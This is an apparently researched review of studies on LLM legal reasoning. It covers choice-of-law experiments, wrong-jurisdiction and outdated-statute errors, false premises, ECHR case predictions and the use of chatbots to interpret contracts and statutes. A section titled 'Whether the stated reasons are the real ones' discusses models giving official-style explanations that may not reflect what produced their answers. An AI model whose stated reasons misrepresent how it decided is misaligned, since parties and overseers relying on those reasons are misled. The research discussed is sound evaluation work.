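Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the more sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree. GPT-5 gave clear and accurate reasons for every decision, and still scored 100% when Posner and Saran reworded the instructions and told it that it was in an experiment.

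GPT-4.1, which also misidentified the legal issue in the Polish exam, scored 50% because it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. It apparently always chose the law of the parties' home state, so its correct South Dakota decisions are poor evidence that it was applying South Dakota law. A developer who had tested it only on South Dakota cases would have seen no errors.

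GPT-4o's 21 wrong decisions were all in South Dakota. In 12 of them, it wrote that the parties lived in different states. They did by the time of the trial, but the test depends on where they lived when the crash happened. Nine of the 17 judges who made the same wrong choice gave the same reason. Like the system that miscounted the tenant's 30 days, GPT-4o and these judges applied the right rule to the wrong date.

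### What the 100% means

A score of 100% here means that GPT-5 always gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann designed to be correct. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law always requires that answer. The "most significant relationship" test is a standard, which leaves more to a judge's discretion than a rule like Wyoming's. Under this test, judges also consider where the injury and the careless conduct took place. One judge chose Kansas law over that of the parties' home state partly because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. Posner and Saran are not sure this choice was wrong.

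If such decisions were legitimate, the 52% figure understates how well the judges did. In Wyoming, where the rule leaves little flexibility, 10 of 13 judges followed it, compared with 22 of 48 in South Dakota. Thirteen judges are too few for a precise estimate, and the two states' tests differ in content as well as flexibility, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

Some judges may also have been avoiding a result they thought unjust. The cap was the legally correct choice for 46% of the judges, but only 31% applied it. Posner and Saran can't rule out that the gap is due to chance, but they point out that 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. They leave open whether a model that always follows the formal law is a better or worse judge.

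For legal research, the experiment's more important limit is that GPT-5 didn't have to identify the issue or find the sources. The instructions told it to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, and it received the findings of fact, a memo from each side and the full text of every authority the memos cited. A person who asks a chatbot how much compensation they could get for a crash in Kansas may not know that another state's law could apply. The experiment shows that a good model can apply a choice-of-law test reliably once someone has identified the question and collected the sources.

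Posner and Saran's earlier *Judge AI* (2026) found similar results using an appeal in a war-crimes case. One precedent required prosecutors to prove that the defendant's help was "specifically directed" at the crimes, and another did not. GPT-4o's decisions followed whichever precedent it received and did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Law students had shown the same pattern, but the 31 federal judges who decided the same appeal gave less weight to precedent and more to sympathy.

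A memo that relied on the first of those two precedents in a court bound by the second would apply the wrong standard. It would expect prosecutors to prove something the law didn't require, and it might recommend a hopeless appeal. A memo could also put the burden of proof on the wrong side, for example by requiring the defendant to show that the help was *not* directed at the crimes.

### Answers from the wrong country

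Users often don't say where they live. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's rules models assume when this happens. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese versions that named no country. Seven American and Chinese models produced 2,520 responses, and a bilingual annotator recorded the country each response assumed.

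When the instructions required a single direct answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used China's. Without that instruction, models more often gave a general answer to the English prompts or compared several countries. A company that tells its chatbot to be direct may therefore make it apply the wrong country's law more often. The prompts were much shorter than most real questions, so the percentages don't show how often users get the wrong country's law. But Wang and Suresh cite a news report from the 2026 tax season about accountants in Canada who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

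Naming the country doesn't always solve the problem. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked models about the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the minor's legal representative may have to consent beforehand or approve it afterwards.

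Models could often pick the correct set of three conclusions from a list but then failed to match each conclusion to its country. Every rule in such an answer is real, but some readers get the wrong one for their country. The benchmark may understate the problem because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other models agreed on its answer and cited matching sources, which would tend to remove the questions that models find hardest.

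Models are also much more accurate on some countries' laws than on others. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked three models which article of a data protection law contained a given rule. They were right 94–100% of the time for the EU's GDPR but 6.5–40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's law. Most of the answers about the Saudi law gave a specific wrong article with no sign of doubt. A firm that tested a system only on European law would overestimate its accuracy on Saudi law.

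### Old law and new law

A court usually applies the law that was in force when the relevant events took place. A model may apply an outdated rule because the legislature changed it after the model was trained, or it may apply the current rule to events that an older rule governs.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested both in *Asking For An Old Friend*, using 312 questions about German statutes. In one question, a landlord gives notice in February 2025 and the tenant objects by email. The objection is valid because, since 1 January 2025, the law has required only text that names the sender. Before then, the tenant needed a signed letter. A model that learned the old version would cite the correct section of the German Civil Code but tell the tenant that the objection was invalid.

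In another question, an auditor carelessly approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so an answer based on the current statute would make the auditor liable for the full loss.

Prior and colleagues compared several sources of information, including the model's memory, web search, and a system that identified the date in the question and retrieved only the versions of statutes in force on that date. In each table cell, the first percentage is the share of answers with a fully correct outcome, and the second is the share with fully correct reasoning.

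| Model and type of question | Memory only | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law changed after training | 40% / 0% | 47% / 3% | 83% / 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after training | 24% / 0% | 63% / 17% | 87% / 51% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law governs | 50% / 12% | 47% / 26% | 73% / 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law governs | 35% / 4% | 64% / 42% | 79% / 53% |

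In its first result, ChatGPT-5.1 would have scored 40% on outcomes alone, although none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, such as "valid" and "invalid", so a model could be right by luck.

The date filter helped most. Web search was less reliable. Models that used it did worse on events before late October 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines tend to return current versions of a statute. An LLM judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated at 0.85 with those of a legal expert who checked 192 of them.

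Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found a strong preference for new law among nine models. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the old ones to many earlier events. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016, for example, might have to use the earlier law. Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them decided under the old statutes. They gave models the facts and claims from samples of these cases, and compared the provisions each model chose with those the court had cited:

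$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{provisions the model cited in the right version}}{\text{provisions that the court or the model cited}}$$

If the court applied two articles of the old Contract Law, and the model cited one correctly but used the Civil Code's version of the other, the score is 1/2. With extended reasoning, all nine models averaged above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law.

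The models mostly had the legal knowledge they failed to apply. In tests by Huang and colleagues, they identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time and answered more than 80% of questions about the timing rules correctly. Some improved when the prompt reminded them to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied retroactively, without hinting at the answer. This reminder raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from at most 0.15 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from at most 0.03 to between 0.10 and 0.13. The reminder is worth adding to a prompt because it takes almost no effort, but even Gemini's score of 0.5 is far too low to rely on.

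The date filter that worked well on the German questions may also help less in cases like these. It took the date from the question, and each question had one decisive date. A real dispute may involve a contract signed in 2016, a breach in 2020 and a lawsuit in 2023. Before a system can retrieve the right version of the law, someone has to settle the legal question of which date matters. China's rules also let some new provisions apply to earlier events, for instance to fill gaps in the old law.

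These results come from questions that researchers chose because the version of the law mattered. Across more varied questions, the average effect may be small. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, found that reading the current text of an amended law instead of the older version that applied lowered models' scores by about 0.25 points out of 10. Missing a repealed law lowered scores by about 0.8 points. Having any legal text added between 0.8 and 2.4 points, so a system with a slightly outdated collection may still be better than a model working from memory. But even when the average loss is small, a few clients can get completely wrong advice.

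A firm also can't count on a model to keep its collection up to date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models were asked to update a statute by following the instructions in an amending law. They produced exactly the right text 50% of the time for a single amendment and 21% of the time for a chain of amendments.

### A missing exception

In another of Prior and colleagues' questions, set in March 2017, a German police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order is unlawful because the statute generally reserves that decision for a judge. An amendment added an exception for certain traffic offences, including drunk driving, only in August 2017.

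Suppose the officer had stopped the driver that September. An answer could quote the general rule accurately, cite the right section and conclude that the order was unlawful. It would be wrong because it left out the exception. A citation checker would probably accept it, since the section contains the rule. To find the error, someone has to read the rest of the section, and sometimes other sections.

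People can also disagree about whether an exception applies. In the car crash experiment, two judges in the Wyoming version avoided the Kansas cap by citing a public policy exception to the rule about the place of the accident. Under the experiment's design, both decisions counted as errors.

### False premises

A question can contain a mistake. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* gives the example "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision?" Ginsburg joined the majority, and a good answer says so. In the paper's example of a bad answer, the model replies that she wanted to leave marriage policy to the states. Refusing to discuss the case would also be unhelpful, because the user would go on believing she dissented.

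Models vary widely in how often they accept false premises. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 questions with false assumptions about Islamic law. GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted the assumption in 18–25% of them, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 86%. Adding worked examples to the prompt made acceptance more common, perhaps because models learned the form of an answer from the examples but not the knowledge needed to question the premise.

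Real clients' claims are rarely as easy to check as how a judge voted. Clients give their own side of a dispute, often with a legal conclusion already in it. A tenant who asks how to sue a landlord for returning a deposit late has assumed that it was late. A lawyer would first ask when the tenant handed back the keys. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated consultations, found that they often accepted the client's version of events without checking it and built legal arguments for it. The result can look like careful work, since the law it cites may be real and relevant.

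### Free speech cases in Strasbourg

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of judgment than the choice between two states' laws in the car crash experiment. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The model had to predict whether the Court found a violation and explain why.

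The Court approaches these cases in four steps:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression? If not, there is no violation.
2. Did the interference have a basis in the country's law? If not, there is a violation.
3. Did it serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety or protecting someone's reputation? If not, there is a violation.
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society? This depends on whether there was a pressing need for it, whether a milder measure would have worked, and whether the state's reasons were good enough. If it wasn't necessary, there is a violation.

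Raina and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. One left the method to the model, one gave the four steps as written by a legal expert, and one had the model work out the steps from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students and three LLM judges rated how comprehensively each answer dealt with each step compared with the Court's own judgment.

| Instructions | Students' rating (of 5) | LLM judges' rating (of 5) | Correct predictions |
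|---|---|---|---|
| No method given | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Steps taken from the guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

The expert's steps led to fuller reasoning but no better predictions. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been as accurate as GPT-5.4 with either set of steps. The 82% is one more correct case out of 22 than 77%. Across all the rated answers, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08.

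That correlation suggests that thorough reasoning is a poor sign of a correct result, but the evidence is limited. Most ratings were near the top of the scale and most predictions were correct, so a real connection would have been hard to detect. The students also rated how comprehensive the reasoning was, which is different from whether it was valid, since an answer can cover all four steps at length and still make a bad mistake in one.

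The students' ratings were within a point of one another 87% of the time, partly because they gave so many high scores. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.09, compared with 0.41 among the LLM judges. But the judges' ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33, so the judges seem to share a way of grading that differs from the students'.

Raina and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's reasoning as complete in structure but shallow in substance. Average ratings of about 4 out of 5 hardly support that, but their comparison of its answers with the Court's judgments is better evidence. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family had sent. The prisoner said they were about physiotherapy and a real estate course. The Court accepted that the prison had acted lawfully. It found the restriction proportionate because large bundles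 of printouts can hide messages and staff can't reasonably check every page.

When given the expert's steps, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly suggested the interference was unlawful. Under step 2, that should have settled the case, but the model reached no firm conclusion and went on to the next step. It also relied on a Turkish judge's ruling that a higher court had not followed, and it missed the practical problem of searching the printouts. Some of these errors arose because the model didn't have the parties' submissions, which showed that nobody disputed the legal basis.

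The expert's instructions, as printed in the paper, contain an error. The last step tells the model to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary, when it should say if it was *not*. GPT-5.4's predictions were almost the same as with the other two sets of instructions, so either the paper misprints the step or the model largely did not follow it. Even specialists could easily miss the mistake, because the sentence reads naturally either way.

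### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Raina and colleagues graded the reasons GPT-5.4 wrote in its answers, but those reasons may not reflect how it reached its predictions. Before answering, the model produced an average of about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning, depending on the instructions. OpenAI may provide a short summary of this reasoning, but when the instructions gave no method, the summary was empty in half of the cases. Readers therefore can't compare the written explanation with the hidden reasoning.

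A model's correct statement of the law can mislead readers about how it decides cases. The models Huang and colleagues tested could usually answer questions about the rules for which version of a statute applies, but they didn't apply those rules when deciding cases. A memo in which such a model explained the rules correctly therefore wouldn't show that it had used them to choose the version of the statute.

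Changing the facts gives better evidence of which rule a model applies. If a model really applies Wyoming's rule, its answer should change when the accident is moved to another state and stay the same when the driver is changed to a drug dealer. GPT-5's answers did both. GPT-4.1's answers followed the parties' home state in both courts, which no single explanation would have revealed. The method shows which facts affect the result, but not what happens inside the model.

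Human judges don't always give their real reasons either, as Posner and Saran point out. None of the 17 judges who wrongly chose Nebraska law in South Dakota mentioned that Nebraska had no cap, although the overall pattern suggests some wanted to avoid a cap. GPT-4o mentioned the lack of a cap in 7 of its 21 wrong decisions. Models learn partly from published opinions, so they may also learn to give the official kind of explanation regardless of what determined the answer.

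How much it matters whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer depends on what the reasons are for. A lawyer who asks a model for an argument can check it against the sources and use it if it is sound, however the model arrived at it. The question matters more for advice, because a client may rely on the reasons to judge whether a new fact changes the answer. In a court judgment or an arbitration award, the parties are entitled to reasons as well as a result. The losing side uses them to decide whether to appeal, and in common-law countries later courts use them to work out what precedent the case sets. If the stated reasons had no effect on the result, the losing side could prove every one of them wrong without addressing what decided the case.

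## Whether a model's reading of a disputed text can be trusted

The car crash experiment was designed so that each court had one correct answer. A dispute between an insurer and a contractor over whether "landscaping" covers a trampoline has no such answer. A lawyer can confirm that a model quoted the policy correctly but has no way to check the model's interpretation of the word.

Many US judges settle such disputes by looking for a text's ordinary meaning, which is what it would mean to an ordinary speaker. They have traditionally relied on their own sense of English and on dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys or large collections of text. Since 2024, a few have also asked chatbots. Scholars call this generative interpretation, after a 2024 article of that name by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman.

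### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

The two best-known examples come from Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein) describes both in detail. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) concerned a policy that covered liability for "landscaping". The policyholder had installed an in-ground trampoline, allegedly carelessly. The court decided the case without ruling on the word, but Newsom wrote a concurring opinion about it. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and Newsom thought the definition sensible. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes when asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping.

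A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the same court reviewed the sentence of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Federal guidelines call for a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The wording varied, but the models consistently described physical restraint as requiring tangible force, through bodily contact or a device. Pointing a gun seems to fall outside that definition, yet the court held that the provision applied. The models' answers did not decide either case.

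### The argument from training data

Newsom's argument has five steps:

1. Judges should give legal texts their ordinary meaning.
2. Ordinary meaning depends on how ordinary people use words.
3. Models train on an enormous amount of writing of every kind, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads.
4. Because of this training, their predictions reflect how people use words.
5. A model's answer to a question about a word is therefore evidence of the word's ordinary meaning.

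In *Deleon*, Newsom gave models only a supporting role alongside dictionaries. He also argued that models compare well with dictionaries on transparency, because judges can publish the full question they put to a chatbot and its full answer, but they rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

Critics mostly attack the last two steps. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that exposure to text doesn't make something an authority on language. A calculator wouldn't become a better guide to English if someone typed the whole training set into it. We believe models can write fluently because we have seen them do it, and a claim that they measure ordinary meaning needs the same kind of evidence.

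Asking a model what a word means is also different from observing how people use it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) think the model's answer probably draws on what people have written *about* language, such as dictionary entries and forum discussions. If so, ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" may be closer to a paraphrased dictionary entry than to a survey of usage, and a judge who consults both ChatGPT and a dictionary has less independent evidence than it seems.

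Newsom judged the model's answers by whether they "squared with" his own impression of the word. Grimmelmann and colleagues ask what he would have done if they hadn't. A judge learns little from a model if he trusts it only when it agrees with what he already thinks.

They group their objections under two headings. The *reliability gap* is the lack of proof that the method would give the same answer if something irrelevant changed, such as the wording of the question. The *epistemic gap* is the lack of proof that the answer measures meaning. A method can be consistent without measuring meaning, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives consistent readings without measuring temperature.

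### Asking the same question again

When Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two *Snell* questions to GPT-3.5, it replied that installing a trampoline is not typically landscaping. A model picks its words partly at random, and each word affects the ones that follow, so small differences in its definition of "landscaping" could influence its verdict on the trampoline. A yes was three times as likely as a no when the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", but the verdict tended to be no when the definition included "ordinary meaning".

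The wording of the question also affected the answers. Over 1,000 runs, Newsom's version got twice as many yeses as noes, but when the first question was "whats landscaping mean?", noes outnumbered yeses six to one.

Models' answers were just as unstable on a dispute from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. When Arbel and Hoffman tested an OpenAI model, it gave "second" a 94.72% probability of being the next word of its answer and "first" 0.68%. Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the test on a later OpenAI model, and "first" was more than twice as likely as "second".

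Even within that later model, the preference depended on the sentence it was completing. "First" was more likely in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely in "the date of the ___ filing". When the team turned the question into multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 both tended to choose option A, whichever answer it contained, so two models can agree because of the order of the options rather than the content of the contract.

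Most of these tests used GPT-3.5-era models, which few people would choose today. GPT-4 seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but how readily it committed to an answer changed with the spouses' names.

Purushothama and colleagues describe two other studies of rewording. Waldon and others deliberately reversed the answers to Newsom's questions by making subtle changes to the wording. This shows that a lawyer who wants a particular answer can often find a question that produces it, but not how often an innocent change of wording would matter. Choi's study is better evidence of that. Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from the 2024 article, and found that the answers of various models depended considerably on the wording.

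In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) used Choi's figures to calculate how often a paraphrase reversed GPT-4.1's verdict. The rate was at most 1.8% and 3.0% in two of the disputes, respectively, and between 2% and 9% in a third. In the other two, it was 28–52% and 31–47%. They argue that this instability is manageable because a court can measure it and ignore the model where it is high. But the measurement depends on how the model's answers are read. Choi used two methods, and for one dispute the first implies that at least 28% of paraphrases changed the verdict, while the second implies at most 3.5%.

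A judge who asks a model a question only once, as in *Snell*, can't tell a stable answer from a random one. Newsom's repeated queries in *Deleon* were an improvement, but they all used the same wording, so they tested only how much the answers varied by chance.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Purushothama and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one, Steve's car insurance covers "car accessories", and an accident damages the GPS device in the car. Is he covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory"? Waldon and others had earlier put these scenarios to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States, about 30 of whom answered each one.

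The team gave the scenarios to 15 models and asked each question in nine ways, keeping the facts and the policy the same. Some versions asked for "yes or no" and others for "no or yes". Some asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage. Others offered two lettered options, in either order.

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict with all nine phrasings. Changing "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" shifted the largest Llama model's share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points.

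Unanimity is a very strict standard, however, because one phrasing asked whether the model *disagreed* that the person was *not* covered, which confuses people too. Even without the four most disruptive phrasings, verdicts were unanimous only 33% of the time.

The table shows results for five of the models. The second column is the share of scenarios on which the model gave the same verdict for at least eight of the nine phrasings. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's answers account for, using the phrasing that worked best for that model. The last column shows how often the model's verdict matched the majority human answer, after the team used the human answers to set the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered".

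| Model | Same verdict on 8 or 9 phrasings | Best R² with people | Matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B | 14% | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Gemma 7B | 14% | 0.06 | 60% |
| Always answering "covered" | – | – | 61% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the second most consistent of these models, but when asked the plain yes-or-no question, it answered "not covered" in all 138 scenarios. It was consistent partly because its answers depended little on what it was asked to judge.

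GPT-4's R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which is fairly strong. But the method makes every model look better by choosing its best phrasing and cut-off after the results are known. Even with that advantage, GPT-4 disagreed with the majority of people in about one scenario in six. In one of these, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17% of people thought the sculptor was covered.

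Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. Purushothama and colleagues think an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of such a tool. They also describe a study by Martínez, who tested GPT-4 on words from decided US cases. It sided with the lay majority on 78% of items, or 83% where there was a clear majority, and Martínez concluded that models can track the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. Both views are reasonable. A model might improve on a judge working alone with a dictionary, but it is a poor substitute for a poll of 100 ordinary speakers, which Chief Justice Roberts once suggested was probably the most useful method.

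### Newer models

Fourteen of the 15 models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and had no more than 70 billion parameters. The other was GPT-4, included for reference. Newsom's argument relies on the amount of text a model has seen, so Purushothama and colleagues mostly used models with little training beyond that text. Their results are good evidence against the argument, but weaker evidence about the products lawyers use now.

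Petersen and others have since tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with newly collected human answers. With extended reasoning, it was relatively robust to changes in phrasing, but according to Purushothama and colleagues, its correlation with human judgement was "still lacking". If this holds for other recent models, progress has narrowed the reliability gap more than the epistemic gap.

Arbel and Hoffman reply that people disagree with one another too. In part of Choi's study, people and models judged whether certain things fit a word, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the human average, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a model to be perfect, but it implies that asking one of these models is about as informative as asking one stranger.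 A survey is useful because it averages many people's answers. Asking the same model 100 times doesn't have that effect, because the variation in its answers reflects the model's inconsistency, not differences among people.

### What the answers should match

To close the epistemic gap, researchers need a trusted standard to compare a model's answers with, and surveys are one candidate. Grimmelman and colleagues cite a study by Engel and McAdams that compared GPT-3.5's answers about statutory terms with those of 2,800 English speakers in a survey. Three of the four ways of questioning the model gave results that differed significantly from the survey. Arbel and Hoffman cite later work by Kruse, who simulated individual respondents instead of asking a model for an overall answer, and accurately reproduced the answers of 2,835 people. Such results apply only to the method tested, so they would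 not support a judge who simply types a question into a chatbot.

Court decisions are another possible standard, but people tend to abandon it when they prefer the model's answer. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases, and it reached the Court's result in 27, or 73%. Unikowsky didn't treat the other ten as errors and wrote that Claude's analysis was often more persuasive than the Court's. He may be right, but then the Court's decisions can't also be the standard for whether Claude's answers are correct.

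Grimmelmann and colleagues concluded that no experiment could show whether generative interpretation gets the right answer, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman designed their 2026 study to answer this objection.

### Hiding a clause the parties wrote

Their study concerns contracts, where courts generally agree that the goal is to give the parties what they intended. When a contract doesn't address a problem, a court may supply a term to fill the gap. Scholars have long assumed that the rest of the contract reveals little about what the parties would have wanted, and that judges who fill gaps are therefore mostly applying general legal rules or their own policy views.

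Arbel and Hoffman tested this assumption by creating gaps in signed contracts. They hid one clause in each contract, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose the correct outcome from four options. The hidden clause determined which option was correct. The first three contracts came from court files behind a paywall, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

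| Dispute | What the hidden clause provided |
|---|---|
| A musician cancels a show after an injury. Does the booking agency still earn its commission? | Yes, unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation |
| A day after hiring lawyers, an injured worker accepts a settlement without telling them. Are they owed a fee? | Yes, the full contingency fee |
| A drinks company forecasts a need for 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses them. Must it pay? | Yes, for stock the manufacturer held because of an order or forecast |

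The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice, and six models. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Lay readers chose the right outcome 55% of the time and lawyers 59%. Law students did only slightly better than lay readers. The models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The lawyers' small lead over the other human readers wasn't statistically significant, and on the bottles contract they did worse than both students and lay readers. Most of those who got it wrong assumed that the buyer had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement but not the one these parties had agreed to.

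The bottles contract was also the hardest for the models, which chose the right outcome in 84 of 120 runs. In all 84 of those runs, the model then gave the wrong answer to a follow-up question about what price the manufacturer could charge. In 81 of them, it chose the price listed in section 1, although the hidden clause set a different one. Human readers did much better on this question. Across all three disputes, however, models answered both the main question and the follow-up correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people.

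The comparison with people is limited because the lawyers were a small group, recruited largely through alumni connections. Everyone also read a long contract for an online survey, and a lawyer with a client would read it differently.

### Reading the contract or knowing the market

A model could also find the right answer without reading the contract closely, because it has seen thousands of similar ones. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only each contract's title and the dispute. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. Since guessing would score 25%, about two-thirds of the models' accuracy above chance came from general knowledge of such deals and one-third from the contract itself.

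The average hides a large difference between contracts. Without the text, accuracy didn't fall on the lawyers' fee or the bottles, but it dropped to barely above chance on the musician's contract. So the models needed the text mainly for the contract with unusual terms.

In another version, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side but left the questions and options the same. Accuracy fell to 60%. They report that the models' predictions shifted with the new text, but also call the models "excessively obstinate". They don't plainly state which option counted as correct for the rewritten contracts, so the 60% figure doesn't clearly show how often the models followed the new text.

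The researchers also tried to rule out that the models were just good at multiple-choice tests. For 145 newly filed agreements, they asked which party should win instead of offering four options. Seeing the contract raised accuracy on the disputes that models found hardest from 26% to 49%, so the models were clearly using the text. But there were only two possible answers, so even with the contract they did no better than chance on these disputes.

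### 119 recent contracts

Three contracts are too few to support a general claim, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the four-option test on 119 commercial contracts filed with the US securities regulator, most of them in 2026. The six models chose the right outcome 87% of the time, and each model scored between 84% and 92%. Memorisation can't explain this, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025 and were right on 91.1% and 88.4% of the 112 contracts filed after that.

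Accuracy depended heavily on how standardised the contract was:

| Type of contract or clause | Correct |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes | 98% |
| Securities and subscription agreements | 96% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Registration rights | 67% |
| Indemnification provisions | 61% |

Arbel and Hoffman also had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual legal or market rule. The models were right 93.6% of the time when a clause followed the rule and 59.8% of the time when it reversed the rule. A model that only recited standard terms would have scored close to zero on the reversed clauses, so the models must have drawn on the rest of the contract. The 59.8% is a rough figure, though, because the overall accuracy implies that only about 22 clauses reversed the rule, assuming every clause fell into one of the two groups.

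Arbel and Hoffman write that even this lower rate beat every group of people they tested, but those people read only the original three contracts. The lawyers' 59% and the models' 59.8% therefore come from different questions and don't show that a model is better than a lawyer at reading an unusual deal.

Using several models gives less protection than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All six models misread the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Each of the five had a clause that reversed a standard rule. One let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the licensor's consent. When every model agrees, the answer is probably right for a standard contract, but all six could be wrong if a party negotiated an exception.

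### From a hidden clause to a disputed one

The masking experiment answers part of the epistemic objection. It shows that a contract contains a good deal of evidence about its missing terms, and that models can use this evidence to predict what the parties wrote. These predictions can be checked against the original wording.

*Snell* is different because both sides could read the word "landscaping" in the policy and disagreed about whether it covered a trampoline. A model could have predicted perfectly that the policy would contain the word without helping to decide what it covered. This gap between predicting a word and interpreting it is wider in *Deleon*, because sentencing guidelines are not a bargain between two parties whose intentions a court could try to recover.

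The experiment can't avoid disputed meanings entirely either, because someone has to decide what the hidden clause means in order to mark the answers. In the bottles contract, the clause let the manufacturer charge for stock it held because of a forecast, and also mentioned stock held for more than three months. One option was that the buyer must pay because it had given a forecast, and another was that it must pay because the bottles had been in storage for a long time. Arbel and Hoffman counted only the first as correct, though they acknowledge that the second is tempting and that the clause's grammar is awkward. Their reading is sensible, but the manufacturer's lawyer might well have argued for the other one.

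Parties sometimes leave a point out of a contract because they can't agree on it and don't want to lose the deal. There is then no shared intention to recover, and Arbel and Hoffman accept that their results provide little evidence about such cases. They also note that disputes with predictable outcomes tend to settle, so the ones that reach a judge may be harder than their test questions.

They propose letting a party offer a model's prediction as evidence, not letting models decide cases. The party would also give the model's name and version, the prompt and the settings. The other side could run its own query and challenge the first. This would expose much of the instability that can't be seen from a single query. For contracts, they also suggest a "choice of model" clause, in which the parties agree at signing which model a court should consult, so that nobody can search for a favourable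 one after a dispute begins.

Grimmelman and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of this idea. They argued that agreeing on a model in advance isn't enough if the wording of the question can change the answer, and that the parties can't settle the wording without knowing what they will dispute. If they do know, they could negotiate that point directly. Arbel and Hoffman partly agree, since they expect parties with such a clause to run the contract through the model before signing. A party that dislikes the prediction can then ask for an express term, although it may stay silent if it could lose the deal by raising the point.

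## How often current systems produce fully correct legal work

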